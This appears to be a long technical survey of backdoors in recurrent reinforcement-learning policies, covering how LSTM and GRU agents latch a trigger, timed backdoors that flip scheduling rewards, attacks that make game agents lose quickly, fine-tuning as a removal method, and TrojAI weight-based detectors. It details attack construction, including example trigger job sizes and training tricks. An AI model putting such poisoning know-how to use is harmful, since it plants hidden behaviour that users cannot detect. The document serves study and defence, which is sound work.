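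An LSTM can latch even if its forget gate is below 1. Suppose a cell loses a tenth of its value at every step, but its own positive output causes the input gate and candidate to add 0.1. A cell value of 1 then stays at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The feedback runs through the U terms in the equations, which connect every unit to every other, so a latch may involve a group of units. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) distinguishes ordinary LSTM and GRU layers, which store long memories across the network, from its new cell, which can latch on its own.

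### Why latches are hard to learn

A good latch quickly cancels small disturbances. Near its resting value, the unit with w = 2 reduces a disturbance to about 17% of its size at each step, so after five steps only about 0.01% remains. This protects the stored bit from noise but hinders training, because gradient-based training depends on how a small change at an early step would affect the final result, and that effect shrinks just as fast.

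Bengio and colleagues proved that any latch of this kind either stores the bit robustly and loses the learning signal, or keeps the signal and becomes sensitive to noise. In their simulations, training often failed on long sequences even though the network had only one unit and one bit to store. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) likewise describes a network with two stable states as a perfect working memory that is poorly suited to learning long delays. The difficulty of learning long delays may partly explain why Yang and colleagues' gradual curriculum helped, since only a few steps separate the trigger from the reward on a 5×5 grid.

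Networks can still learn latches when a task requires them. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, trained LSTMs to report the order of two symbols that appeared within the first 49 steps of a sequence. They compared an ordinary LSTM with one whose weights they restricted so that it had only one resting state for a given constant input. Both were perfect on sequences of 50 and 100 steps. At 200 steps, the ordinary LSTM was still perfect, but the restricted one scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At 300 steps, the ordinary LSTM also scored at chance. The restricted LSTM's fading memory could therefore retain the symbols for about 50 steps in this task, but not for 150.

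*Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) includes a reinforcement learning task that closely resembles the car's trip to the junction. The agent's first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor, and nothing it sees on the way repeats this. With a corridor of length 200, the GRU agents' scores rose with the number of different resting states their networks could reach. This is only a correlation, but networks first trained to have many resting states generally learned the long corridor sooner than ordinary ones, which suggests that the resting states helped.

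### How Yang and colleagues' agents responded to the trigger

Yang and colleagues compared the internal states of their clean and backdoored agents on 27×27 grids with about 90 to 100 holes. They ran both agents 350 times with a trigger at step 12 and 350 times without one, placing the holes at random each time. They then plotted the average hidden and cell values of each agent's 96 LSTM units over time and sorted the responses into three types.

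| Response | What happens after the trigger | Clean agent | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | the value changes sharply, then soon returns to its normal range | observed | observed |
| None | the value does not change significantly | observed | observed |
| Step | the value leaves its normal range for a long time | not observed | observed |

The impulse responses show that even the clean agent responded to the unusual patch, but the effect did not last. A latch would produce the step responses, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that the units with these responses keep track of the trigger.

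The plots alone can't confirm this, because a slowly fading trace would look similar. After step 12, an agent needs perhaps a few dozen more steps to cross the grid, and a cell with a forget gate of 0.99 would still hold 74% of its value 30 steps after the trigger. To distinguish the two, a researcher could keep the agent moving for several hundred steps, or disturb the unit slightly and see whether it returns to the same value.

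A step response might also result from the changed route. Once triggered, the backdoored agent walks toward the left side of the grid, so a unit that tracks its position or direction will leave its normal range and stay outside it. Many recurrent agents seem to carry this kind of information. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that moved around an open arena, and their positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and future could be decoded from their current recurrent state. The clean grid-world agent continued toward the user's destination, so a position-tracking unit in its network would have shown no such shift.

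### Changing the destination by hand

Yang and colleagues switched an agent's destination by editing the step-response units by hand, which is the best evidence that these units affect the goal. If the units had only tracked the agent's position, editing them might have made the agent lose its way, but probably would not have sent it to the other destination. The researchers saw a similar effect in other backdoored agents.

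The edited agents still avoided the holes, so the goal and the ability to navigate seem to be partly separate in the network. The paper does not specify how large the edits were or whether the researchers repeated them at every step. If a single edit changed the destination permanently, the network must have kept the new value by itself, as a latch would. If the researchers had to repeat the edit at every step, the experiment shows only that the policy uses these units to choose its destination.

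Edits to a clean agent had a less lasting effect in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers could make the agent stick to one of two equally good plans by editing its hidden state. But if they imposed a worse plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it once the editing stopped.

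The difference is probably due to what each agent can still observe. The Sokoban agent always sees the whole board, so its network can recalculate a plan at any time. The grid-world agent's later observations do not show whether the trigger appeared, so its network cannot use them to correct a false record. For the same reason, a real trigger can have a lasting effect.

### Does the record occupy a few units or many?

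Yang and colleagues conjecture that an LSTM stores long-term information in very few cells, but they show only representative units and do not count those with step responses. They also suspect that backdoored agents use more units to store information than clean agents do. The editing results do not show that the edited units are the only ones that hold the record, because changing a few units in a network with feedback can push many others into a new state.

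In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test on a Sokoban agent. Its network has 96 channels, each a grid of values that matches the layout of the board. The researchers inspected the channels one by one and identified 59 "path channels" that store the planned movements of the boxes and the agent. They then erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, but still let those channels respond to new information.

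Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, whereas erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The plan was therefore spread over many channels. A similar test on a backdoored agent could erase the memory of the step-response units alone, then the memory of all the other units, and check each time whether the agent still went to the attacker's destination.

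A Sokoban plan contains far more information than a yes/no record, so these figures do not refute Yang and colleagues' conjecture. The figures may be a better guide to backdoors with more complicated goals, such as following a particular vehicle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can sometimes read such information directly. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of internal values, to predict where the agent would later push each box. The probes did much better with the agent's cell state than with the board alone. The researchers could also steer the agent by altering the plans they had found.

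Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a network can store a future action without carrying it out early. In Sokoban, two boxes sometimes had to pass through the same square in different directions. One channel represented the second box's move well in advance, but the move appeared in the channel for immediate moves only after the first box had passed. Delayed backdoors need a similar separation between storing an action and carrying it out, although the Sokoban agent could keep checking its plan against the board.

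Other recent work suggests that the record could be a repeating loop of hidden states rather than a steady value. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and video games and let each agent attempt the same task repeatedly without clearing its memory. The hidden state settled into a loop that repeated with each attempt, and it returned to this loop after a disturbance. Each behavior had its own loop, which resembled the loops of similar behaviors.

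A backdoor might therefore switch the network from one loop to another. Each unit would continue to rise and fall, so its average value might hardly change, and a search for step responses could miss the memory of the trigger. However, Li and colleagues did not study backdoors, and the loops they found developed over repeated attempts at one task. A single trip across a grid may be too short for a loop to form.

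Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) offer another account for tasks with continuous movement. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, they argue that the hidden state tracks how expected future reward would change if the agent's physical state changed slightly. In a continuous version of the grid world, moving right would increase expected reward before the trigger, and moving left would increase it afterwards. If this account applies to backdoored policies, the trigger could change many of the values that guide movement, and the network might have no single unit that records whether the trigger has appeared.

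### Unintended activation and deactivation

The record can also change without the attacker's trigger. In 1,000 trials without a trigger on an empty 23×23 grid, the clean agent always reached the user's destination, while the backdoored agent never did and went to the attacker's destination instead. An empty grid has the same layout every time, so this was one failure repeated 1,000 times. Yang and colleagues found that the backdoored agent's step-response units left their normal range between steps 23 and 30. The example they plotted rose suddenly at about step 24.

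The size and emptiness of the grid both seem to have mattered. Without a trigger, the same agent succeeded every time on empty grids of 7×7, 11×11, 15×15 and 19×19. On the 23×23 grid, adding 23 holes raised its success rate from 0 to 88.5%, and adding 46 raised it to 91.4%. The clean agent scored 99.4% and 96.4% on those two grids, so the gap between the agents shrank from 100 percentage points with no holes to about 11 with 23 holes and 5 with 46.

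A plausible explanation is that a long series of blank observations gradually pushed the record over its threshold. Such a series would have been rare in training, which used 17×17 grids with 30 holes. No single blank observation would have to resemble the trigger. Similarly, the weak input in the one-unit example flipped the latch only because it lasted three steps. Yang and colleagues also blame sequences of common observations, but they did not test how many blank cells it takes.

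In the opposite error, a triggered agent switched back to the user's destination. The value of one of its step-response units dropped suddenly at step 20. Ordinary fading is unlikely to explain this drop, because a trace that fades at a constant rate would have declined gradually.

Yang and colleagues suspect the input and forget gates, either of which could cause a sudden change in the stored value under the cell equation. If the forget gate falls to 0.1 for a single step, it removes 90% of the stored value. If the input gate opens fully, a new candidate value can overwrite the old one. But the published plots show hidden and cell values, not gate values, so neither explanation has direct support. Yang and colleagues also suggest that "peephole" connections, which let the gates use the cell's own value, could reduce unintended activations, but they did not test this.

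These errors mean that someone could switch the agent's goal without knowing the trigger. An attacker would have to find a sequence of ordinary scenes that changes the record, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to do so efficiently. They compare such sequences to adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network fail even though nobody has planted a backdoor in it.

### Would a clean agent show a step response too?

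Yang and colleagues caution that a step response does not prove there is a backdoor. A clean agent might also need one if it had to make a long U-turn around a row of holes. While walking away from its destination, it would have to remember that it was going around an obstacle, or it might turn back too early.

The experiment could easily have missed such a memory because it compared runs with and without a patch at step 12, and that patch means nothing to a clean agent. If one of the clean agent's units latched whenever the agent reached a dead end, it would do so at different times in different runs, with or without the trigger, and averaging would largely hide it. The absence of step responses in the clean agent therefore shows only that its network did not retain the trigger. The network may still have had latches for other events.

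There is good reason to expect latches in clean agents, since the more successful agents in Lambrechts and colleagues' corridor task had more resting states available. Yang and colleagues' clean agent had less need for a latch because its destination was always in the same corner. If a monitor reset every unit that stayed outside its normal range, as they propose, it could also make a clean agent forget which way to turn.

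## How long does the behavior last, and can the attacker set its length?

A network with a latch can keep misbehaving for the rest of an episode, but two groups designed attacks that need a shorter memory. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to misbehave for a set number of steps and then return to normal. Wang and colleagues trained one to lose a game as fast as possible, before it could forget the trigger. The attacker can set the length quite accurately for attacks of three to seven steps. Longer attacks also work, but there is little evidence that they end on time.

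### A backdoor with a timer

Yu and colleagues' policy schedules jobs in a simulated cloud-computing system. It receives 1,000 jobs, one per step, and assigns each to one of ten virtual machines. Half of the machines suit jobs that mostly compute, and the other half suit jobs that mostly move data. The policy's input is the current job's type and size and the waiting times at nine of the machines. The task is partially observable because the policy never receives the tenth waiting time.

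The reward r for a job is its ideal running time divided by the time from its arrival to its completion. A typical job needs 0.1 seconds. If it starts immediately, r is 1. If it first waits 0.3 seconds, it takes 0.4 seconds altogether, and r is 0.25.

The trigger is a relation among several successive inputs, apparently job sizes. In one version, the second job is 2.6 to 3 units smaller than the first, and the third is 90 to 100 units larger than the second. The fourth is 12 to 25 units smaller than the third and 70 to 79 units larger than the first. Jobs of size 150, 147.2, 242 and 224 would fit. An attacker could send them as an ordinary customer, and no single job would reveal the trigger.

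Such a sequence rarely occurs by chance. Job sizes average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so a jump of 90 or more from one job to the next happens less than once in a thousand pairs. Someone who examined the differences between successive jobs could therefore notice the trigger.

When the last job of the trigger arrives, the attacker changes the reward from r to 1 − r for L steps, then restores the ordinary reward. During those steps, a job that starts immediately earns 0, and the job that waited 0.3 seconds earns 0.75. The policy therefore learns to choose bad machines for L steps and good ones at all other times.

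To stop the behavior after a set time, the network has to track how long ago the trigger appeared, as well as whether it appeared. A fading trace could do both. With a forget gate of 0.9, a trace of size 1 falls to 0.53 after six steps and 0.48 after seven, so a policy that misbehaved whenever the trace was above 0.5 would stop after about seven steps. Fading is a problem for a permanent backdoor but might help a timed one. Yu and colleagues did not examine the network's internal values, so it is unknown whether their policy kept time in this way.

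### Training on steps in their original order

The policy is a deep recurrent Q-network, which combines LSTM layers with Q-learning. Q-learning trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The network trains repeatedly on past steps sampled from a replay memory that holds 10,000 of them.

Q-learning often samples individual steps at random. In this attack, the network would then receive flipped rewards without the trigger that preceded them. The same choice of machine in the same situation would earn r in one sample and 1 − r in another, and the network could only learn a value between the two. Yu and colleagues therefore sample steps in sequence, 64 at a time, so that the LSTM processes the trigger before the altered rewards.

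Longer attacks make this harder. If each sample is an unbroken run of 64 steps, 64 possible runs include the last flipped reward. With a four-job trigger, 55 of those runs also contain the whole trigger when L = 7, but only 20 do when L = 42. In the other 44, the network must learn from at least one flipped reward without having processed the complete trigger.

In their main tests, Yu and colleagues limited both the trigger and L to ten steps because, they explain, an LSTM needs more units and longer training to remember a longer history. They exceeded this limit in one further test.

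### Did the behavior stop on time?

To measure how well the behavior follows the timer, Yu and colleagues define an attack persistence rate:

1 − |D_designed − D_observed| / D_designed,

where D_designed is the number of steps the attacker intended and D_observed is the number of steps the attack lasted. If the attacker intended 7 steps and the attack lasted 6, the rate is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

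An attack that lasted 8 steps would also score 0.86, so the measure does not distinguish stopping early from running over. A one-step error also lowers the score less for longer attacks, by only 0.02 when L is 42 compared with 0.33 when L is 3. The paper does not explain how steps were classified as part of the attack, which is not obvious when some bad assignments cause only a short delay.

The researchers tested four triggers at five job arrival rates, from 10 to 30 per second. The table gives averages over the five rates. Attack success is the share of triggers after which performance fell by any amount. Clean performance is the backdoored policy's reward without the trigger, as a share of a normal policy's reward.

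| Trigger | Jobs in the trigger | L | Attack success | Persistence rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four differences | 4 | 7 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Differences with an "or" | 4 | 4 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Differences with an "if–then–else" | 5 | 6 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Differences over six jobs | 6 | 3 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Yu and colleagues report an average clean performance of 97.8% and an average attack success of 97.5%, but their detailed results give these numbers the other way round. They seem to have swapped the two. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

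For the seven-step attack, a persistence rate of 98.8% means the attack's length was off by less than a tenth of a step on average. If every error was a single step, about one attack in twelve had the wrong length.

The "if–then–else" trigger was the weakest. At 10 jobs per second, its success rate was 91% and its persistence rate was 93%. Its training also took longer to settle, and a larger LSTM helped, especially one with more layers. Recognizing the trigger was probably the hard part, since the policy with the simpler four-job trigger had to misbehave for one step longer and still did better on all three measures.

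Yu and colleagues conclude that longer attacks succeed more often and last closer to their intended duration. Their four triggers are too few to establish this, because the longest attack did best but the second longest did worst. Clean performance followed a clearer pattern, at about 97% for the two longer attacks and about 98% for the two shorter ones. A longer attack alters more rewards in the training data, so some harm to normal behavior is plausible.

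### Longer durations

Rewards and response times quickly returned to normal after an attack ended. When two triggers came close together, the second attack caused longer delays than the first because the machines had not yet cleared their queues. Delays can therefore continue after the policy stops misbehaving, so a log of response times would not show exactly when it recovered.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues raised L to 42 for the first trigger, and the attack did more damage. They report this run only as a plot, without a persistence rate, so it shows that an LSTM can keep up the behavior for much longer than ten steps, but not how precisely the behavior stops.

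In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) set L to 20 in the video game StarCraft. Eight allied soldiers, each with a policy that has a GRU layer, fight a computer-controlled enemy. Only one policy has the backdoor. The trigger is an enemy soldier moving back and forth at a particular distance for five steps. The backdoored soldier then leaves the main fight but stays within sight of its teammates, and some of them follow it or stop attacking.

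With one of the two training algorithms, the trigger cut the team's winning rate from about 96% to about 8%. Without the trigger, the rate stayed within 4% of the original. In the game that Yu, Yan and Liu describe in detail, the attack ran from step 11 to step 30, and a normal game was over at about step 31. By the time the backdoored soldier should have returned to normal, its team was dead. The experiment therefore shows that the attack is strong with a GRU network, but not that the attacker can set its length. *BLAST* (2025) describes a similar trigger, which also makes the team lose quickly.

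### Losing before the memory fades

Wang and colleagues tested their attack in four games between two simulated bodies. Run to Goal is a race toward opposite finish lines, with one version for four-legged "ants" and one for humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another that tries to block it. In Sumo, each humanoid tries to knock the other down.

Standing still is the simplest way to lose, but it can take a long time. In the ant race, for example, a motionless ant gets in its opponent's way. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to lose quickly. They reversed the game's reward and added a fixed penalty for every step. The table shows the average number of steps this policy took to lose to a normal opponent.

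| Game | Policy trained to lose | Motionless body |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223 | 266 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 54 | 110 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 63 | 72 |
| Sumo | 40 | 61 |

The training cut the number of steps by 12% to 51%. In the humanoid games, the LSTM then has to follow the losing policy for only about 40 to 60 steps. The ant race still takes more than 200 steps, well into the range where Wang and colleagues expected the memory to fail.

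The LSTM then learned to imitate a hand-written program that included this losing policy. The trigger was an opponent that stood still, usually at the start of the game. In Sumo, the opponent waited about 60 steps before standing still, because a game without contact counts as a tie.

### Results in the four games

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each condition. In the table, the number before each arrow is the victim's result without the trigger, and the number after it is the result with the trigger.

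| Game | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0% → 0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

The victim won less often in every game, but it did not always lose more often. In the humanoid race, most triggered games ended in a tie, presumably because neither body reached its line. The victim's losses, which are the attacker's wins, fell from 52.2% to 20.8% of games. Wang and colleagues' statement that the victim's losses increased by 4% to 33% fits only the other three games.

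Without the trigger, the victim won almost as often as a normal agent in three of the games. In Sumo, it won 28.1% of games and a normal agent won 35.5%, so the backdoor noticeably lowered its win rate there.

The size of the effect also depends on the trigger or on details of the training. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack with other triggers, such as a bent limb. In the humanoid race, their backdoored agents won 34.7% of games against an opponent that made the trigger moves, while a normal agent facing the same moves won 47.0%. The difference is about 12 percentage points, compared with a drop of 37 in the original attack.

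### Trigger length and poisoning rate

Wang and colleagues also varied how long the opponent stood still. The table shows the victim's winning rate.

| Steps standing still | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
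| 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |

Longer triggers generally worked better, but they are a poor test of persistence. Most of the victim's 500 sampled games ended after 60 to 70 steps, so an opponent set to stand still for the first 100 steps often did so until the game ended. Because the trigger was present throughout those games, an instant backdoor could have produced the same result.

The five-step trigger is more informative because it leaves most of the game for the behavior to continue. It reduced the victim's winning rate by 36 percentage points in the humanoid race, 22 in You Shall Not Pass and 12 in Sumo, but only 9 in the ant race, which lasts much longer. This could mean that the network's memory of the trigger fades over a few hundred steps, or that the network often failed to detect such a short trigger. The winning rates don't show which explanation is correct.

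In the ant race, the victim also won fewer triggered games as the poisoning rate, the share of training games that contained the trigger, increased. It won 44.2% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, 40.7% at 20%, 32.6% at 30% and 26.0% at 40%. The backdoor's effect was barely noticeable at 10%, since the victim won 49.9% of games without a trigger. Yu and colleagues' method adds different material to the training data, so these percentages are not a general guide to how much poisoning a persistent backdoor needs.

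### Can more training remove the backdoor?

A user might retrain a downloaded policy on normal games to try to erase any backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning with 1,000 normal games and 200 passes through the data, then showed the trigger again.

| Game | Triggered wins before | Triggered wins after | Wins without trigger, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% |
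| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in most games but did not remove it. Wins with the trigger present rose in three games and fell in one. Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the wins lost to the trigger in Sumo, but about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted the new data in the humanoid race. Another 500 passes changed the winning rates by about one percentage point.

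The likely reason is that normal games almost never contain the trigger. If the network's record of the trigger stays at "not seen" throughout training, the losing policy never runs, so there are no bad actions to correct. Any improvement must come from side effects of changing weights that both policies share.

Later results support this explanation. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the backdoored agents and retrained them on matches that included suspected triggers, replacing the losing actions with better ones. In every game tested, the repaired agents won more triggered matches than agents given ordinary fine-tuning. This repair requires finding a working trigger first.

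### Does either study isolate memory?

The LSTM in Wang and colleagues' attack may not need to remember much, because the opponent's standing still affects what the victim observes later. Suppose the opponent stands still for the first 25 steps of a race and then starts to run. At step 40, the victim is well on its way while the opponent is still near its starting place. The victim observes both bodies, so a policy without memory could infer from their positions that the opponent had probably stood still.

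The victim's physical state can also prolong the effect. Once a humanoid has started to fall, even a normal policy may not be able to keep it upright. Guo and colleagues ran the losing policy directly and found that its reward became clearly worse than a normal policy's only after about 40 steps. A change of behavior during the trigger could therefore cause a fall well after the trigger had ended, even if the network no longer retained any information about the trigger.

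Guo and colleagues found that their rebuilt Sumo agents often failed when the opponent did something unusual that was not the trigger. They suspect that the agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. Some of the damage in Sumo may therefore come from general fragility rather than from a backdoor that retains information about a particular event.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with a normal agent rules out the explanation that the trigger moves alone make the opponent harder to beat, but the moves could still leave a trace in the positions of the bodies.

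To settle whether the attack depends on memory, the researchers could train a network without recurrence on the same recorded games as a control. If it lost as often as the LSTM after the trigger, the surroundings would be enough to explain the attack. If it returned to normal play as soon as the opponent moved again, the LSTM's additional losses would be due to memory. Such a network should be able to play most of these games, since Guo and colleagues used networks without memory for the normal agents in every game except Sumo.

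Another test would need no new training. The researchers could clear the victim's hidden and cell states as soon as the trigger ended and let the game continue. They would also have to clear these states in games without a trigger, in case the reset itself made the victim perform worse.

The evidence for memory is stronger in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Each observation contains only one job, and the trigger depends on the sizes of four to six jobs, so the policy needs memory to recognize it. The queues could still help sustain the attack, because bad assignments lengthen them and the policy receives nine of the ten waiting times. But the queues are likely to be long when the attack is due to end, so a policy that misbehaved in response to long queues would tend to continue, whereas this one stopped almost exactly on time.

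That argument is not conclusive, since the policy might have used the growing queues to track how much time had passed. The same-observations test, run with recorded jobs and waiting times, would show whether it did. If the copy that had received the trigger chose worse machines for L steps and then went back to choosing the same machines as the other copy, the timer would have to be in the LSTM.

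### A brief trigger or a brief attack?

The two groups disagree about what makes a persistent backdoor hard to notice. Yang and colleagues emphasize a short trigger, because people and detectors have less time to find one that appears in a single frame. Yu and colleagues emphasize limiting how long the behavior lasts, since it is easier to notice if it never stops.

Both points are reasonable, and they trade off. Suppose a trigger ends at job 200 of 1,000. A permanent backdoor would affect about 800 jobs, and a seven-step backdoor would affect seven. An inspector who examined 20 decisions at random and could recognize a bad one would almost certainly catch the permanent attack but would have only a 13% chance of catching the short one.

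The short attack also does far less harm. To affect 800 jobs, the attacker would have to repeat the trigger about 114 times, and the repeated pattern of job sizes might become the easiest part of the attack to detect. A set duration suits an attacker who needs one short disruption at the right moment, while a permanent change suits one who wants a long effect but has only one chance to show the trigger.

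Some attacks do their harm all at once. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, train a simulated self-driving car with a GRU network to crash after another car makes a particular series of maneuvers. Once the car has crashed, it doesn't matter how much longer the backdoor would have lasted. Similarly, the grid-world agent's trip ends when it reaches the wrong corner.

Yu and Liu limited how long the altered reward lasts, partly because altering it permanently after every trigger would fill too much of the replay memory with malicious behavior and make the car drive worse in normal traffic. In the scheduling example, one permanent attack would alter about 80% of the rewards in its episode, while a seven-step attack would alter 0.7%. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing whole episodes with and without the trigger.

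The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the OFF-trigger that Yang and colleagues proposed would let the attacker choose the duration during deployment, although the attacker would have to be present a second time. A timer needs no second signal, but the attacker cannot extend the attack or cut it short. Neither group compared a permanent attack with one that ends, so it is unknown how much harder a timed attack is to notice.

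## Can a backdoored recurrent policy be found before deployment?

Researchers have found backdoored recurrent policies before deployment, but with help a buyer would rarely have. In a competition held by TrojAI, IARPA's research program on backdoors, the better detectors gave a backdoored GRU agent a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 95% of the time. The teams could learn from similar agents labeled as clean or backdoored. Other methods need no labels and search for events that make a policy fail, but they require a simulator and work only if the backdoor does obvious harm. Ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor unless the trigger is fairly common.

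### Why ordinary tests miss it

To catch a persistent backdoor, a tester has to produce the trigger and then keep watching until the behavior changes. Testing the policy on isolated observations won't work, because the harmful action depends on an earlier observation. Short runs can also fail. The car that sees the card at step 2 drives normally until the junction, so a tester who stopped after step 3 would miss the backdoor.

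In the ball-and-key task of Ashcraft and colleagues, the chance of meeting the trigger depends on its size. The three-square Room Trigger appears by chance about once in 216 episodes. In 100 random episodes, there is a 63% chance that it never appears. In 1,000, it is almost certain to appear, and the agent will pick the wrong object about four or five times. A tester could investigate those errors, but the trigger is out of view by the time the agent chooses, so the tester would have to look back to the first observation to find the cause.

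The End Trigger covers nine squares, seven on the far wall and the last two of the corridor. A tester would need about 7 million random episodes for an even chance of seeing it once, or about 1.5 billion if the backdoor requires both triggers together.

Someone who suspected the three squares in the room could try all 216 patterns with every arrangement of the objects in only 864 episodes, but nothing about the task gives a reason to suspect those squares.

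### The Colorful Memory agents

Ashcraft and colleagues' agents receive a view of the 7×7 patch of squares in front of them. A small image-processing network condenses this view and passes it to two GRU layers, which carry the memory. Separate layers then choose an action and, during training, estimate the expected reward. Each GRU layer has 64 hidden values in the smaller version and 256 in the larger one.

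Some agents learned to respond to the Room Trigger, some to the End Trigger, and some only to both at once. The agent has to remember only the Room Trigger along the corridor, because the End Trigger is in view at the junction. The End Trigger may still require a few steps of memory, since the TrojAI program's final report describes the patterns as out of view once the agent heads for either object.

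The training on near-trigger patterns, which reduced unintended activations, probably also makes the backdoor harder to find. Without it, a tester who tried a pattern similar to the trigger might see the agent make some wrong choices, and could then change one square at a time until it failed consistently. The training should leave few or no such errors to guide the search.

Ashcraft and colleagues selected 24 backdoored and 24 clean agents from their training runs for closer study, four of each for every combination of network size and trigger type. All 48 succeeded every time on the normal task, and the backdoored agents picked the wrong object every time the trigger appeared. When the trigger appeared, clean agents picked the wrong object in 2% of episodes for the small network and 5% for the large one.

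The published results pool the three trigger types, so they don't show how often training succeeded for each type. Of the 360 backdoored networks, 242 reached 95% success on the triggered task, but these could include many End Trigger agents and relatively few that learned to remember the Room Trigger. Pooling loses no information about the selected agents, because they all had to score 100%.

### Inspecting the weights

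A detector that examines only a network's weights does not run the policy, so it needs neither the trigger nor a long enough test. It can work whether the target behavior lasts one step or a whole episode, but only if training a backdoor leaves a recognizable mark in the weights.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several detectors of this kind. One calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and sometimes the singular values, which summarize the structure of a weight matrix. A standard classifier then learns from labeled networks which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor.

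Another detector uses the weights themselves. It places all of a network's weights in one long list θ and calculates

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b)),

where the vector w and the number b come from training on labeled networks. Because a network can have far more weights than there are labeled examples, the detector first selects the 25 most informative groups of weights and then up to 1,000 individual weights within them.

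This approach has a problem with networks that start from different random weights. The units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in one network may not correspond to the 500th weight in another. Sorting the weights in each group by size removes this ambiguity but discards their positions. On one set of networks that recognize handwritten digits, sorting raised the detector's score from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.87.

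These scores are ROC-AUC values, the main measure in the later TrojAI rounds. A detector gives each network a suspicion score, and the user rejects networks that score above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more backdoors but rejects more clean networks. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoors caught against the share of clean networks rejected at every cutoff, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

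The weight-based methods worked well on agents without memory. In the simplest lava grid, the layer-statistics detector scored 0.99 and the individual-weight detector scored 1.00. When the lava squares were placed at random and the trigger was a cross-shaped group of them, the detectors scored 0.95 and 0.89, respectively.

### How detectors did on agents with memory

The TrojAI round on Colorful Memory, in September 2024, used 24 backdoored and 24 clean agents, which match Ashcraft and colleagues' selection in number and design. Seventeen detectors from five teams had a mean AUC of 0.947, meaning that the average detector correctly ranked about 545 of the 576 possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean agent. The best team's detector scored 0.981.

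Reese and colleagues included only the 17 detectors that had an AUC of at least 0.85, gave reasonably accurate probabilities, and could analyze more than half of the agents. The mean across these detectors therefore overstates how well a typical entry did.

The same cut applied to two rounds on agents without memory.

| Environment | Memory | Agents | Detectors | Mean AUC | Best team's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
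| Lava grid with cross-shaped trigger | none | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | GRU | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Three-wheeled robot | none | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

Memory did not make the backdoors much harder to detect, if at all. The mean for the GRU agents is almost the same as for the robot and only 0.042 below the lava grid. In a set of 24 backdoored and 24 clean agents, moving one backdoored agent from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the detector's result by the same amount. The tasks, networks and detectors also differed between rounds, so the table does not isolate the effect of memory.

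The result is still encouraging because the clean agents in this task also need memory. They have to remember the ball or key along the corridor, so a detector could not succeed just by recognizing that a network stores something for a long time. However, Reese and colleagues treated the detectors as black boxes, so the scores do not show what the detectors found or whether it was related to the memory of the trigger.

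### Which agents were hard to classify?

Reese and colleagues also examined which properties of an agent affected the detectors' accuracy. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree (a simple model made of yes/no questions) to predict the detector's performance from the agents' recorded properties. They then measured how much each property changed the prediction.

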